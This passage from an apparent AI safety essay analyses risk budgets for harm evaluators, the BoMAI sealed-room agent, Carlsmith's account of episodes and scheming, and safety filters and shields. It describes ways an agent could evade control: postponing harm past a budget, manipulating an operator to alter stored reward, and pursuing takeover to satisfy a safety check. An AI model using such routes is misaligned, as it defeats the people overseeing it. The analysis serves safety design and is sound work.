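
### Resets, running totals and risk budgets

In the mental-health chatbot example from Bengio and colleagues, 100 users each receive 100 safety-critical replies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reply makes the user slightly more dependent and adds 0.1 percentage points to that user's risk of severe harm, and that the replies are spread over five years, with two conversations a year and ten replies in each. The table compares four rules, assuming that the evaluator estimates every reply correctly.

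| Rule | Replies released to each user | Added risk per user | Users harmed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 points per reply | 100 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| At most 1 point per conversation, then a reset | 100 | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| At most 1 point per year | 50 | 4.9% | 4.9 |
| A running total of at most 1 point, with no reset | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0 |

Resetting the evaluation after each conversation achieves nothing, because the user's dependence carries over to the next one. A reset makes sense only where the risk also ends, as it might if engineers restored a computer from a clean backup between tasks.

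The running total is the safest rule here, but it permanently silences the chatbot after the first conversation. It would eventually silence a harmless chatbot too. If the evaluator assigned every harmless reply a risk of 0.01 points, the total would reach its limit after 100 replies. Silence can also be dangerous for a user who turns to the chatbot in a crisis.

The yearly limit is a risk budget, the total harm probability that a system may use over a period of operation. For a deployment of limited length, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing A_safe among the answers, either by setting a fixed limit for each or by letting the system draw on a shared budget as it goes. Both methods require knowing how the increase in harm probability from each answer relates to the total. Fixed limits are simpler but wasteful. If 1 point is divided equally among 1,000 answers, each gets 0.001 points, and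 the guardrail will block a valuable answer that carries 0.01 points of risk even if the other 999 carry none. A shared budget would allow that answer. Bengio and colleagues leave resets for each episode, running totals and a changing α to future work.

When the agent takes an action, the evaluator should count all the harm it forecasts from that action against the agent's risk budget, including harm after the budget period ends. Otherwise the agent could avoid the limit by postponing harm. With this rule, the budget period can be one year while the evaluation horizon is twenty. The system shouldn't increase the budget for averted harm, because a takeover would then give the agent a large allowance. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the surrounding code has to track the budget. Copies have to share one budget, a case the theorem doesn't cover because it concerns a single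 predictor.

The definition of harm also affects the count. In the example, H is severe harm to N initially healthy users. If N is fifty, one reply to one user hardly changes the probability of H, so a limit in percentage points would almost never apply. Counting harm to each user separately avoids this problem.

The 10^−20,000 chance that Bengio and colleagues calculate for this example doesn't make a budget unnecessary, because the wrong approvals may share a single cause. But a budget wouldn't help if the predictor had never learned how gradual influence harms people, because every reply would count as zero against the budget.

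### The agent in the sealed room

A training episode limits what an agent can gain, so the episode's boundary has to hold against an agent that would benefit from getting around it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent designed around such a boundary. BoMAI is myopic in that it maximizes only the reward for the current episode.

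BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button that ends the episode and then opens the door, and the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps. The episode also has a time limit. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who leaves after all the rewards for that episode have been given, so gaining power outside would earn the agent nothing. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) keeps the same arrangement.

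This boundary is better than a date or the end of a task because the agent's influence can leave only by crossing it. But Cohen and colleagues found a weakness in it. The rewards are stored in a computer's memory, so the agent could take its reward to be either the number the operator typed or the number the computer has stored. Both theories fit everything the agent has seen, as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Under the second theory, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the stored number.

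Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to make the second theory less plausible to the agent from the start. The agent chooses among models of the world, and each unit of memory a model uses during an episode multiplies its starting weight by β, a number below 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra units cut the weight by a factor of about 1,000. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens uses less memory than one that tracks outside events while the agent works. The researchers prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles on models that give it no reason to influence the outside world approaches 1.

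The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model with the dangerous feature needs more memory than the true one. The paper supports this by reporting that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments, which is fairly thin evidence. Another serious limit is that the result only holds "eventually", so it doesn't cover the agent's early episodes. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world under a vast number of theories.

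The sealed room removes the agent's reason to plan for the outside world, but the agent's answers still have effects there. Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, and that being correct helps only if the operator can recognize it. They don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, and expect that people could adjust the system until it worked. That seems optimistic for an answer such as a drug design, whose harm might appear years later. A harm evaluator with a long horizon could check the answer before it leaves the room, while the agent that wrote it remained myopic.

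### The episode that training rewards

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the episode that designers have in mind from the period over which training actually rewards an agent for its results. A designer may think of each conversation as an episode, but if training also rewards the agent's effects on later conversations, the real episode is longer.

An episode's length limits which plans can benefit an agent that wants only reward within that episode. Carlsmith supposes that no AI system could seize control for at least six months. If the episode is shorter than that, such an agent has no reason to help with a takeover. It would have a reason to expose other systems that were planning one, if that earned reward before the episode ended. This protection weakens as developers train agents on longer tasks, which need longer episodes.

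Developers can also lengthen an episode by accident, through an ordinary safety practice. Suppose a company reviews old runs every few months and lowers the reward wherever it finds cheating. An agent might come to care about the final number in the database, and it would then have a reason to stop anyone from ever changing it. Carlsmith points out that this could give the agent a reason to gain and keep power indefinitely. BoMAI's stored reward creates the same problem.

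Developers can test what an agent wants by offering it reward for bad behavior within the episode and making sure it knows the offer is real. An agent that cares only about reward in the episode should accept. An agent with longer-term aims might refuse, because behaving well now could bring it more power later. Acceptance is therefore some evidence about the agent's planning horizon, but refusal is ambiguous, since a well-behaved agent could also refuse.

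An experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how a training process can reward effects that the agent's learning rule ignores. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating earns one point more in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor is set to zero, so the agent should defect every time.

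With ordinary training, agents nearly always defected. They often learned to cooperate once the researchers added population-based training, which runs several agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. This selection favors agents that have set themselves up for a good next round, even though their own learning rules give that round no weight. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection.

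Cooperation also appeared when selection happened after every round, so a longer view can't explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent inclined to cooperate has probably just cooperated, so it collects the benefit when selection happens. A similar correlation led to cooperation under Q-learning, a learning method that involved no selection between agents. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, despite a discount factor of zero.

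As a remedy, the researchers moved each agent to a different copy of the game after every round, so that the benefit of cooperating went to another agent. This reduced cooperation to almost the normal level in most settings, although with ten agents and selection after every round it could still reach 20%. The remedy failed in a simulated news service, where showing an article changed what users liked and whether they came back. There, population-based training produced more accurate predictions of users' clicks but also changed users' interests faster and further.

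These learners were very small, and the agent in the game had a single adjustable number, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how strongly it affects a large language model. The mechanism doesn't depend on size, though, and it is a reason to ban choosing between predictors by their results after release, as Bengio and colleagues do in their 2026 design.

### Ending where a safe fallback exists

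Control engineers can use a short horizon and still account for what happens after it. A predictive safety filter checks each proposed action a few steps ahead and requires the last predicted state to be one from which a known fallback would keep the system safe. These states form the terminal safe set.

Suppose a car is traveling toward a wall at 30 meters per second, and its brakes slow it by 6 meters per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the braking rate, so it needs 900/12 = 75 meters to stop. A simple filter that blocks an action only if the car would hit the wall within two seconds at its present speed activates when the wall is 60 meters away. The car then brakes but still hits the wall at about 13 meters per second.

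A predictive safety filter also requires that, at the end of the period it checks, the car is at least its stopping distance from the wall. With a one-second check, the filter lets the car keep its speed at 105 meters, because a second later the car will be 75 meters from the wall and will have just enough room to stop. At 104 meters, the filter makes the car slow down. This filter prevents the crash even though it checks only half as far ahead as the simple one.

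The guarantee lasts because braking never takes the car out of the safe set. While the car brakes at the full rate, its distance to the wall and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so a car that could stop in time at the beginning can still do so a moment later. Suppose the filter has approved a plan of several steps that ends in the safe set. After the first step, the car can follow the rest of that plan and add one step of braking, and this new plan also ends in the safe set. So whenever one plan passes, another will pass at the next step. Engineers call this property recursive feasibility, and because of it, checking one second ahead at each step is enough to guarantee safety for the whole drive.

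How far ahead the filter must look depends on how much the designer knows about the fallback. If the designer knows only that a parked car is safe, every plan has to end with the car at rest, so the filter must look five seconds ahead, which is how long the car takes to stop from this speed. If the designer also knows the formula for the stopping distance, looking one second ahead is enough.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use a related device called a shield, which restricts an agent to actions that keep it safe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields that treat the situation as a game between the agent and its environment. For every state, the designer computes which actions leave the agent able to avoid harm forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits exactly those. The designer does this before the agent starts, so the shield doesn't need to look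 ahead while the agent is running, but the method requires a complete model of the game.

Where no such model exists, a shield can search a few steps ahead. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, using each game's emulator to simulate what would happen. They wrote 43 safety rules, such as not letting a gun overheat, and tested agents from five training methods. All the agents broke 24 of the rules, and only 4 rules were never broken. Before each move, the shield then explored the possible futures for a fixed number of steps and, from the actions that stayed safe in all of them, chose the one the agent ranked highest.

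Looking three steps ahead was enough to stop agents from breaking any of the rules that Giacobbe and colleagues considered simple, including the one about overheating, where the agent only has to stop firing. It did the same for some harder rules that the agents had already nearly always kept. But in the bowling game, a ball that misses every pin leaves the player's hand hundreds of frames before the miss, so a shield that detects the miss only three steps ahead can't prevent it. Searching further soon becomes impossible because the games allow up to 18 inputs at each step, which gives up to 5,832 sequences of three inputs and about 3.6 trillion sequences of ten. A terminal safe set would avoid the long search, but someone would first have to work out which throws are going to miss.

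### What a fallback would mean for a harm evaluator

A harm evaluator could apply the same idea by checking whether people could still stop the agent and undo its actions at the end of a short window. An agent that deleted log files would pass if a backup existed. Plan C, the takeover of the region's infrastructure, would fail at a one-year horizon if people could no longer run the infrastructure without the agent. The evaluator could reach that verdict without forecasting fifty years of disasters, and the agent would get no credit for the disasters it averted.

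Plan B is a harder case. After a year, engineers could probably still remove the shortcut, so the plan passes, but nobody will remove it unless they know about the flaw. The car's filter checks the car's position every second and brakes when it has to, but an evaluator without a model of the flaw can't tell when to use the fallback.

A wrong model can do as much damage in the simpler case. If the road is wet and the brakes work half as well, the car needs 150 meters to stop, and the filter will approve positions from which a crash is certain. Engineers handle this by planning for the worst conditions they consider possible. For a region exposed to epidemics and wars, those conditions may leave no safe states, and the filter would then reject every plan.

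A designer could accept a fallback that works with high probability, but then the risks add up again. If the region has a 99% chance each year of remaining in a state from which people can recover, its chance of doing so for fifty years straight is only 60.5%.

Requiring an agent to remain able to stay safe can also favor gaining control, because control helps the agent keep things safe. A self-driving car, for example, could satisfy its safety filter at higher speeds if it also controlled the traffic lights. Suppose an episode must end in a state where the agent can keep the yearly risk of disaster below 0.5%. If ordinary work leaves the risk at 1% and a completed takeover lowers it to 0.2%, only the takeover passes, even though the check covers just one year and the short horizon was meant to discourage takeovers.

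The designer can avoid this by requiring a fallback that people can carry out without the agent, such as taking back the infrastructure within a week and running it at no more than the present risk. Giving the agent more control would then usually count against a plan. Someone would still have to define what counts as being able to take back control and test that ability periodically, because operators who never practice running the grid will lose it even if the agent doesn't interfere.
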